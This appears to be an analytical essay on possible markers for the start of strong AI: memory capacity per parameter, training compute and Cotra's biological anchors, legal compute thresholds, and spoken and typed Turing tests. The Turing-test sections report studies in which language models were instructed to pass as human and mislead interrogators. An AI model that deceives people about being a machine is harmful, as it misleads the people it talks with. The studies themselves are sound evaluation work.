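AI chips reach the computing threshold before the memory threshold, so dropping the memory requirement would give an earlier date for the start of strong AI. This matters for a single processor or a small cluster. The largest AI sites have many times 59 terabytes of memory, so their equipment meets both thresholds, and the remaining question is how much of that memory a model uses.

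### How much a parameter holds

A model's file size overstates what it has learned, just as a count of synaptic states overstates what a person remembers. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much small GPT-style models memorised when trained on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorising them. As the researchers enlarged the training set, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. Those two averages come from models with fewer than 7 million parameters, so applying the result to the largest models is a long extrapolation.

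Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used invented facts in place of random strings and found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), the models reached 2 bits when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Reducing each parameter to 8 bits had almost no effect on capacity, but reducing it to 4 bits lowered capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

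There is probably no universal number of bits that a model can store per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for its own family of models, which had to memorise random labels. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that the figures of 2 and 3.6 bits each apply only to a particular dataset size, and instead fits a formula for the smallest model that can memorise a given number of facts. A fivefold error is tolerable in comparisons with the brain, because estimates for the brain itself differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

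Factual knowledge and skills also change differently as models improve. Li tested models on 1,400 questions about facts, many of them obscure, that models can't work out by reasoning. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, newer models of a given size did no better than older ones. Reasoning and following instructions, by contrast, have needed fewer and fewer parameters. Li cites an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. A threshold in bytes could therefore stay valid for factual knowledge but go out of date within a year for skills.

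### The argument that little memory is enough

Language models also provide an argument that strong AI needs little memory. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At 2 to 3.6 bits each, they hold 44 to 79 gigabytes. If GPT-3 holds a hundred times as much as any one person on the subjects people learn about in words, from grammar to celebrity gossip, then one person holds 0.4 to 0.8 gigabytes of this knowledge. If the areas that store it make up a tenth of the cortex, and the rest stores information at the same density, the whole cortex stores about 4 to 8 gigabytes.

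The hundred and the tenth are both guesses, but a separate calculation also makes the answer plausible. To fill 8 gigabytes by age 25, a person would have to store about 80 bits every second, day and night, which is far more than Landauer's figure implies.

Eight gigabytes is less than a thousandth of a bit per synapse, so anyone making this argument has to explain what all the synapses are for. One possible explanation is that synapses calculate as well as store information, so a piece of knowledge used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. For example, the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately for each patch of the visual field, whereas a computer can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere.

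The argument depends on the disputed assumption that a model like GPT-3 already contains what human-level language ability requires. GPT-3 fell well short of people in many ways. Spare capacity may also be useful, since a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the text that goes into a language model, and an oversized network may make such fast learning possible. Defenders of the small figure reply that the brain's advantage lies in how it learns and has little to do with size. Nobody has settled this, but it matters a great deal for a marker. If fast learning does require spare capacity, 8 gigabytes might hold what an adult has learned and still be too little for a machine that must go on learning.

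A third difficulty is that hardware cannot always use compressed knowledge quickly. A computer that applies an edge detector to every part of an image at once may need many copies of the detector close to its processors, so it can use much more memory than the information alone would require.

### Which memory counts

An AI system has several kinds of memory, and a memory threshold means little unless its author says which kind it counts. Parameters are the closest equivalent of a person's long-term memory, but many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses a few groups for each piece of text. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from a French company, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at a time, according to Mistral (2026).

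A model's total parameter count is a better measure of its stored knowledge than its active parameter count. Li found that among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in factual accuracy, compared with 41 per cent for active parameters. *Saying, Not Knowing* describes experiments in which a model with 32 experts used under 9 per cent of its parameters at a time and lost only about a quarter of its capacity.

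Working memory is the information a system can hold and use during a task. Mistral Large 4 can take in a million tokens (short pieces of text), the equivalent of several long books. A model can use a fact from this text that it didn't learn in training, but it loses the fact when the task ends unless something saves it.

Bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read its memory, limits how much stored knowledge a model can use at conversational speed. To write one token for one user, a model has to read all its active parameters. For Mistral Large 4, that is 52 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Reading them takes about a twentieth of a second at 10^12 bytes per second, which is slightly more than the bandwidth of a V100. Reading 10^14 one-byte synapses once a second would take about a hundred processors with that bandwidth. A brain probably uses only a small part of its memory at a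 time, which would explain why people often need reminding of things they know. A machine that worked the same way would need less bandwidth, but it would still need enough memory to store everything.

External storage is the cheapest kind of memory. Li notes that language models often fail on obscure facts when they rely on their parameters and succeed when they can look the facts up. But three 20-terabyte hard drives hold more than 59 terabytes, so counting any attached storage towards the threshold would produce a false positive for every sizeable archive. The most defensible choice is to count parameters and report working memory and bandwidth separately.

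That choice makes the marker harder for outsiders to check, because the leading closed laboratories do not publish parameter counts. Li's test instead estimates a model's size from the obscure facts it gets right. The estimates are coarse, with a 90 per cent range of about a factor of three in either direction. They will also be too low for a model that refuses to answer.

### Measuring one model against the brain

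Mistral publishes its models' total parameter counts, which makes Mistral Large 4 a convenient test. The model takes up 1.05 terabytes at one byte per parameter. If each parameter can store 2 bits of knowledge, the whole model could hold about 0.26 terabytes.

| Estimate for the brain | Size | File size of 1.05 TB, compared with it | Knowledge of 0.26 TB, compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 8 bits per synapse | 100 TB | 1% | 0.3% |
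| Bartol and colleagues, 4.7 bits per synapse | 59 TB | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Scaling down from GPT-3, at 2 bits per parameter | 4.4 GB | 240 times as large | 60 times as large |
| Landauer, what people retain | 125 MB | 8,400 times as large | 2,100 times as large |

File size is the fairer comparison for the synapse counts, since both measure the number of states the hardware could be in. By that measure, the model has less than a fiftieth of the brain's memory and would need about 59 trillion parameters to match it. The knowledge column is the right comparison for Landauer's figure, because he measured what people can actually recall. The model stores about two thousand times as much knowledge as a person, and would still store 800 times as much at 0.78 bits per parameter.

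Whether the threshold has already been passed also depends on the choice of estimate. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. At 2 bits each, they could hold three times Landauer's 10^9 bits, yet GPT-2 could not stay coherent over longer texts or do arithmetic reliably. A threshold at Landauer's figure would therefore have falsely signalled strong AI that year. A threshold at 59 terabytes avoids that error but would miss strong AI if it appeared in a model the size of Mistral Large 4.

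## Whether enough hardware means strong AI

The largest AI sites already exceed most estimates of the brain's speed and memory. The implications for strong AI depend on three easily confused claims: that the hardware is necessary, that it is sufficient once people have the software, and that the software will soon follow the hardware.

The claim that strong AI requires a certain amount of hardware has the least support. Carlsmith noted that it is easier to show that a given speed is enough than that it is required. He also pointed to a framework from AI Impacts in which different combinations of hardware and software give the same performance, so better software lowers the speed a machine needs. A threshold based on the brain's computing speed would therefore miss any strong AI that used computation more efficiently than the brain does.

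If "the software" means whatever program would make the machine as capable as a brain, then enough hardware plus the software gives strong AI almost by definition. For hardware to mark the start of strong AI, people must also know such a program or know how to produce one. In November 2011, Japan's K computer became the first supercomputer to sustain Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 calculations per second, but nobody had a program that would have made it generally intelligent.

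Kurzweil explains the absence of strong AI by saying that he never thought hardware was enough. As Carlsmith notes, Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to software. He expected researchers to develop it by reverse-engineering the brain and predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The K computer therefore does not refute his forecast. But if strong AI can arrive 18 years after the hardware, the date of the hardware is a poor guide to when strong AI begins.

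The best argument that software will follow hardware is economic. Cold Takes, a blog about forecasts of advanced AI, argues that computing power will probably go from too little to extremely plentiful within a century. If algorithms or training methods then hold AI back, developers will have strong incentives, and several decades, to improve them. This is a good reason to expect strong AI eventually, but the software could arrive decades after the hardware, so we cannot use sufficient hardware to date the start of strong AI.

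### Running a model and training it

Modern AI systems get most of their software through training, which takes much more computation than running the trained system. Moravec and Kurzweil estimated only the computation needed for running.

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gives the rule needed to estimate running compute. In a simple neural network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition every time the network runs. Consider a language model with 49 billion active parameters, slightly fewer than Mistral Large 4 has. To write one token it needs about

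2 × 49 × 10^9 ≈ 10^11 FLOP,

and to write 50 tokens a second it needs about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That is half of Carlsmith's lowest plausible figure for the brain and a twentieth of Moravec's. It is also a generous speed, since people say only about 2.5 words a second in conversation. The sum leaves out some extra work that grows with the length of the text the model is handling.

Training costs about three times as much per token, because the computer also has to work backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter. If developers train the same model on 15 trillion tokens, the total is

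6 × 49 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 ≈ 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

A computer just fast enough to run the model at 50 tokens a second would need about 28,000 years to train it. Carlsmith gives an older example, an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took a billion times as much to train.

A developer would need about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s to finish training in a hundred days. If memory and bandwidth allowed, the same machines could then run about 100,000 copies of the model at once. Hardware can therefore meet a threshold for running compute long before anyone could train the model, and a developer who can train the model can also run it on a large scale. This makes training compute a better marker than running compute for dating strong AI.

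### Turning a brain into a training budget

Cotra asked when developers could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model whose many running copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She defined the model by its effects, so it is close to strong AI but not identical to it. She treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence, and estimated that amount in several ways, which she called biological anchors.

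The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought this too low for a machine because GPT-3 had already trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and because babies may be born with some knowledge from evolution. She "somewhat arbitrarily" set the median a thousand times higher, at about 10^27 FLOP.

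The evolution anchor counts the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra took the average ancestor to be about as capable as a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10^4 FLOP/s. With 10^21 of them alive at any time, for 10^16 seconds, the total is

10^4 × 10^21 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra gave most weight to anchors based on brain size, which combine an estimate of the brain's speed with what researchers know about training neural networks. The formula is

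training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. Cotra centred F on 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, which she centred on 3 × 10^14. K and α describe how many training examples a network needs as it grows. With α at about 0.8, a network ten times larger needs about six times as many examples.

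H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets this feedback almost at once, while one that learns a skill over months may need months for each piece of feedback. Cotra thought the horizon could be anything from one second to several years and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. Lengthening it from a second to a year multiplies the compute required by about 30 million, which is why her medians for a brain-sized model run from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

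She also considered a genome anchor, which keeps the brain's speed but gives the model only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. In Epoch AI's summary of her report, the brain-size anchors together receive 65 per cent of the weight, the genome and evolution anchors 10 per cent each, and the lifetime anchor 5 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

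Cotra adjusted her estimate to account for existing training runs, and any compute marker could do the same. The largest run of 2019 used about 10^23 FLOP to produce AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. She ruled out requirements below that level and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10^27 FLOP, reasoning that if a run that small were enough, some company would already have done it. Later models supported her caution. Google's PaLM, a language model released in 2022, used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, which is more than the unadjusted lifetime figure. PaLM did not have human-level general ability, so a marker at 10^24 FLOP would have been wrong.

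### From a budget to a date

To turn a budget into a date, Cotra had to estimate when developers could afford it. In her model the crossing comes when

money spent × FLOP per dollar ≥ budget with 2020 methods ÷ gain from better algorithms.

Epoch AI lists Cotra's assumptions. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, levelling off after a millionfold fall. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Cotra estimated an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

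*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* used superforecasters' estimates as inputs to Cotra's model, which then gave about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters, who had strong forecasting records and had taken part in a tournament on catastrophic risks, gave a median of 3.75 per cent when asked directly. They evidently doubted that affordable computation would lead to transformative AI as readily as the model implied.

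By 2026 the forecast looked too late to many people in the field. Scott Alexander examined why in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), drawing on John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI's data with a later version of the model by Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of computation, but had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. They had assumed about 30 per cent a year, while Epoch's figure was about 200 per cent.

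Forecasters combine hardware growth and algorithmic gains into a quantity called effective compute. In Epoch's data, the computation used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms made each operation three times as useful each year, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. He puts the gap between the models of 2020 and human level at about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing that gap takes 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's full model, the model's predicted date for AGI moved to 2030.

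Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, because researchers had been optimising directly for a narrow task and nobody could yet optimise for a transformative one. This adjustment explains only part of the error, because even halving every 16 months is a gain of 68 per cent a year, far below 200 per cent. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task, since later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

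The difference matters a great deal for a marker. The table shows what each budget would have become after six years at each rate.

| Anchor | Budget with 2020 methods (FLOP) | In 2026, with gains of 30% a year | In 2026, with gains of 200% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, with Cotra's thousandfold increase | 10^27 | 2 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Brain size, short horizon | 10^31 | 2 × 10^30 | 1.4 × 10^28 |
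| Brain size, long horizon | 10^38 | 2 × 10^37 | 1.4 × 10^35 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 × 10^40 | 1.4 × 10^38 |

In a hundred days at its rated 8-bit speed, Colossus 2 could perform about 2.6 × 10^28 operations. That is roughly one eightieth of the short-horizon budget at the slower rate and almost twice the budget at the faster rate. Whether the machine passes the threshold therefore depends on the rate, which nobody can measure for strong AI because there is no series of strong AIs to compare. Real training runs also fall well short of the rated speed.

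Alexander is encouraged that correcting one parameter in Cotra's model would have produced a very good forecast. But he judges the forecast by whether it agrees with what forecasters now believe, and they could be wrong too. He also reports that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier warned that the model was overconfident because it treated core quantities such as algorithmic progress as single fixed values. The model had given less than a 10 per cent chance to a date as early as today's median forecast.

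### The dispute over the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and long-standing critic of hardware forecasts, thought that better parameters would not fix the method. In his view, the arrival date of strong AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate only the first. They know almost nothing about the other two, and a mistake about either is enough to make the predicted date wrong.

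Yudkowsky illustrated the point with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that strong AI arrives when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers obviously use energy in different ways. He argued that they use computation in equally different ways, and that people find comparisons of computing power plausible only because they understand computation in the brain so poorly. He also expected that estimates based on today's methods would tend to be too high, because researchers look for methods that need less computation and rarely forget the ones they have found.

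*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* objects that most of this criticism is aimed at assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how developers will build transformative AI. Epoch AI's summary supports that reading by describing the training of one huge model as an unusually brute-force route. The forecast date is therefore a soft upper bound, since a route that needs less compute may work sooner. This is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but it weakens compute as a marker, because strong AI may begin well before anyone uses the estimated amount.

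Alexander gives each side some credit. Yudkowsky expected a new approach to make the calculations irrelevant, but Alexander sees no such break by 2026. Progress since 2020 has come largely from computation, as Cotra assumed. Alexander thinks the reasoning models of 2024, which improve their answers by doing more computation while they work, noticeably bent the trend, but not enough to be the change Yudkowsky had in mind. He does think Yudkowsky was basically right to argue that the date would be earlier than 2050, either because existing methods would succeed sooner or because researchers would find better ones.

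A critic who published a reply to Alexander's review disagreed about 2024. Reasoning models had delivered large gains without the hundredfold increase in training compute that separated earlier generations of GPT, and the critic took this to be the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. The reply also criticized averaging the anchors. Alexander had observed that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result. The critic answered that a method that counts the nervous systems of worms is too far removed from the question, and that its moderate estimates are therefore suspect too.

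The complaint about worms is weaker, because a silly estimate at one extreme does not show that the middle estimates are wrong, and Cotra gave most weight to brain size. The point about reasoning models is harder to answer, because it concerns the quantity a compute marker would measure. Defenders of Cotra reply that extra computation when a model is used soon becomes expensive, so the gain may have brought the date forward only once, by a few years.

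### GPT-5 and a fixed threshold

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest test. Each whole-numbered GPT had used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released months earlier, and still did better at many useful tasks such as coding and search.

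Epoch AI's explanation involves the two stages of training: pre-training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and post-training, in which developers refine its behaviour on selected tasks. Pre-training had typically used a hundred times as much computation as post-training. In 2024 researchers found ways to make much better use of post-training, and Epoch estimates that these let a developer cut pre-training computation roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer could match a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch warns that the factor is rough and varies with the benchmark.

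OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and computing power for the necessary experiments, and that competition pushed it to release a model sooner. Epoch expected training compute to start growing again with the next generation, since the savings from post-training would soon run out. GPT-5 is therefore not evidence that computing power has stopped mattering.

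It does show that a fixed threshold can put two models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 would have crossed a line drawn between them, while its more capable successor would have fallen short. This was not an isolated case. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, one of the larger runs, did not clearly outperform the best models from rival companies.

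The comparison also depends on what counts as training, and Epoch AI compared only the final training runs. OpenAI's total spending on computation for research and development probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, which a threshold for the final run leaves out. Developers can also use a large model to write training data for a small one, and there is no agreed rule on whether to count the large model's training in the small model's total.

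### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have nevertheless adopted training compute as a marker of possible danger, though not of strong AI. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also extend these duties to a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

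In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act use the same figure. California's law counts operations from the original training run, later fine-tuning and other major changes. It requires developers above the threshold to publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

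Regulators chose computation because a developer can estimate it before training, whereas dangerous abilities may appear only in tests of the finished model. A compute threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs. The preamble to the EU Act describes training compute as one approximation of a model's capabilities, given the state of the art when the law was passed.

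The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that such thresholds are short-sighted, because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. GPT-5 is evidence for her view. Rough outside estimates put GPT-4.5 above 10^26 FLOP and GPT-5 at about half that. If these estimates are right, GPT-4.5 is above the American threshold and GPT-5, the better model, is below it. Both are above the EU's lower threshold.

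Both figures would fail as markers of strong AI. GPT-4 probably passed 10^25 in 2023 and GPT-4.5 probably passed 10^26 in early 2025, but neither had human-level general ability. A regulator can tolerate such false alarms because they only mean some testing and paperwork for a few large companies. Missing a capable model is more serious, and it becomes more likely each year that algorithms improve while the statutory threshold stays the same.

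The EU duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. In case the figure goes out of date, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature.

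## Spoken conversation as the marker

A conversation test measures what a machine does, so it does not require estimating the brain's computing power or how fast algorithms improve. The best argument for using one as a marker is that open conversation can turn to any subject. An interrogator can ask about a chess opening, then about a quarrel between two sisters, then for a joke that combines them and an explanation of why it is funny. A program with one narrow skill would fail by the second question.

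Developers can't get around this by writing the answers in advance. If an interrogator has only ten sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation of twenty turns can take 10^20 different courses. Storing one byte for each would take more than a million times the 59 terabytes that synapse measurements imply for the whole brain. A machine that can sustain such a conversation must therefore work out its replies as it goes.

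A machine may still dodge the questions. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, keeps a conversation going by turning people's statements into questions, which takes no understanding. The argument therefore depends on interrogators who notice evasions and have time to press for an answer. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives them two hours per interview and accepts that a computer has human-level intelligence if the judges cannot reliably tell that it is a computer. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, note that in 1952 Turing wanted interrogators who were not experts on machines.

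### What speech adds to text

Kurzweil's judges type their questions, as Turing's did. A spoken test would also require the machine to pick out words over traffic or a second voice, and to guess from context the words it missed. It would have to time its replies too. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns, which is too short to compose an answer, so a listener has to predict where a sentence is going before it ends. The machine would also have to stop when someone interrupts, keep talking when someone murmurs agreement, and tell from the tone whether "great, another meeting" is sincere.

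Some of these skills depend on understanding. Predicting the end of a sentence requires following it, and recognising sarcasm requires some knowledge of the speaker. Filtering out noise and producing a natural voice, however, are mostly audio engineering.

A test that requires speech can miss strong AI. A text-only system that could do any intellectual work a person can do would be strong AI, but it would fail the test because it could not hear or speak. If its developer then added speech recognition and a synthetic voice, it might pass with no change in its general ability. Similarly, a deaf person who signs, or someone who has lost their speech to motor neurone disease and types each reply, would do badly on timing and tone, but an examiner could infer nothing about their intelligence from that.

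A speech requirement might prevent some false alarms because it is harder to meet. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They recorded 28 volunteers talking with the systems in English or Chinese, usually for 20 to 60 seconds, and mixed these recordings with conversations between people. In an online game, 397 participants listened to the recordings and gave 2,968 verdicts on whether the second speaker was human. Participants judged the systems human in 7 to 31 per cent of cases, depending on the system. They judged real people human in 87 per cent of cases in English and 70 per cent in Chinese.

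The systems fell short of humans mainly in voice and manner. Raters scored the dialogues on 18 features and put the systems close to human level on logical coherence and on remembering what the other speaker had said, but much lower on rhythm, stress, hesitation and emotional expression. The researchers also had speech synthesisers read out scripts, some of them lightly edited human conversations. Listeners judged these recordings human less often than real conversations, although many of the words had come from people. They judged them human more often than most of the nine systems, however, and Li and colleagues conclude that the systems had trouble with the exchange itself as well as with their voices.

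The experiment left out much of what makes live speech difficult. The researchers evened out the pauses, discarded many human conversations that contained interruptions, and removed recordings in which a system revealed that it was a machine. The listeners could not ask questions. The systems still failed, but they date from 2025, and developers can improve a voice without improving anything else. A spoken test would have correctly ruled out these systems as strong AI, though mostly because of how they sounded. The content of a conversation is far better evidence of general ability, and typed tests examine it directly.

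### From two-minute chats to two-hour interviews

Typed tests differ widely in what they can detect. In the online game *Human or Not?*, about 1.5 million people held two-minute chats and guessed whether their partner was a person or a chatbot. According to Temtsin and colleagues, players facing a chatbot identified it 60 per cent of the time. Some players imitated chatbots to mislead their partners, which made the guesses harder to interpret. Two minutes is long enough to detect a program that cannot manage small talk, but too short to find out what else it can do.

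The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, used sessions of 5 to 25 minutes. The organisers gave a bronze medal to the best chatbot each year, however poor it was. A silver medal required a program to fool half the judges in a direct comparison with a person, and a gold medal also required a robotic body. No program won silver or gold. The contest could rank chatbots by how well they imitated people, but the bronze medal rewarded developers for building programs only for the contest.

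The character a chatbot plays can also lower the judges' expectations. In 2014 the organisers of another event announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, using Turing's 1950 forecast as the pass mark. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made judges more forgiving of its limited conversation. Kurzweil was not persuaded, and he published a transcript of a conversation with it and said he expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

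Kurzweil had $20,000 riding on a much harder version. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet him that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, making 24 hours of typed interviews in all. The people must be strangers to the judges, and every candidate may invent a life story. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

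- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as those of two of the three people.

Two hours gives a judge time to teach the machine an invented game, play it, and return later to something the machine said at the start. The test can therefore detect weaknesses in learning and consistency that a short chat would miss. With only three judges, however, luck plays a large part. If each judge independently has a 30 per cent chance of mistaking the machine for a person, the chance that at least two do so is

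3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22.

A fairly weak machine would thus meet the first condition about one time in five. The second condition, the ranking, makes a lucky pass less likely, but a perfect imitator could also fail it. If the judges could not tell the machine from the people, its rank among the four would be random, and it would meet the second condition only somewhat more than half the time.

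Each session has at least three trials, which would reduce the effect of luck, but the rules do not set how many the machine must win. A committee with one member for each side and a third from the middle ground will have to decide that. The committee also chooses the judges, who do not have to be experts.

The forecasting site Metaculus uses another two-hour test as one condition in a question about the first general AI system. The questioners try to identify the machine by asking difficult questions. Participants can send images and audio files as well as text, so the test would also expose a system that writes fluently but cannot interpret a photograph or a recording. But sending audio files doesn't require taking turns in live speech, as a phone call does, so a machine could pass without that ability.

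### What happened in the three-party tests

The best evidence on short tests comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who first circulated their results in 2025. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human whom the interrogator had to identify.

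In each game, the interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to choose which was the person. The median conversation had eight messages, so interrogators typically sent about four messages to each candidate. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

The researchers tested language models with two kinds of instructions. In the short version, they told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it background such as recent news. In the persona version, they also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human; guessing would produce 50 per cent. The last column comes from a later study of 396 games, each lasting a full fifteen minutes, with 205 new participants from Prolific.

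| Machine | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 | not tested |
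| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 | not tested |

With the persona, all three models passed, in that interrogators could not reliably identify the human. They judged GPT-4.5 to be the human significantly more often than they chose the real person. ELIZA scored low, so the interrogators weren't simply guessing.

Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result from 37 three-player games with GPT-4-Turbo, run at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand with no time limit. The interrogators, none of whom came from computer science or philosophy, took 14 minutes on average and identified the machine in 36 games. When the researchers ran Turing's original comparison, in which a man pretends to be a woman, interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games, about what guessing would produce.

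By Turing's stricter standard, GPT-4-Turbo should have misled interrogators as often as the men did. Interrogators were wrong in 57 per cent of the games between a man and a woman, but in only 3 per cent of those with GPT-4-Turbo. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of a pass are premature. Their result is convincing for GPT-4-Turbo, but that model is older than GPT-4.5. They had also told it to answer in formal language, in at most two sentences and with frequent grammatical errors, whereas the American models had a more carefully chosen character. The rates of 73 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 59 per cent for GPT-5 would both meet the 57 per cent standard, but the participants and settings differed too much for a strict comparison.

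### Human likeness and ability

The persona results also support the main objection to the marker, that judges assess how human a machine seems rather than how capable it is. The added instructions raised GPT-4.5's pass rate from 36 to 73 per cent without improving its knowledge or reasoning. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable program. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

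Most interrogators weren't testing intellectual ability. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When explaining their verdicts, they mentioned spelling mistakes and a natural style more often than intelligence. They were among their most accurate when they judged a candidate to be human because it did not know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test, Study Finds* (2026), Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He adds that the models can seem human but may be less able to work out for themselves what that requires.

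The objection is older than language models. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls the Turing test a measure of the observer's gullibility and cites a 1995 argument by Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford. They thought the test was a harmful goal for computing because a program could pass only by lying and cheating, and they wanted machines that extend human abilities instead of copying them. Turing accepted that his test would miss some intelligent machines, and the need to lie adds to those misses because a strong AI that refused to claim to be human would fail.

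Jones and Bergen reply that style alone cannot explain a pass. Each game compares the machine with a real person, so to reach 50 per cent it has to seem more human than half the people it meets. They also suggest that GPT-4.5 could beat real people because it matched the interrogators' expectations of a human better than many humans do. This is a good answer to the claim that a few spelling mistakes were enough to pass. Passing the test shows that the models have considerable linguistic and social skill, but not that they can plan a project, learn a profession or reason reliably. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* takes a similar view, accepting that machines have passed the test as originally conceived but treating the pass as one piece of evidence among many.

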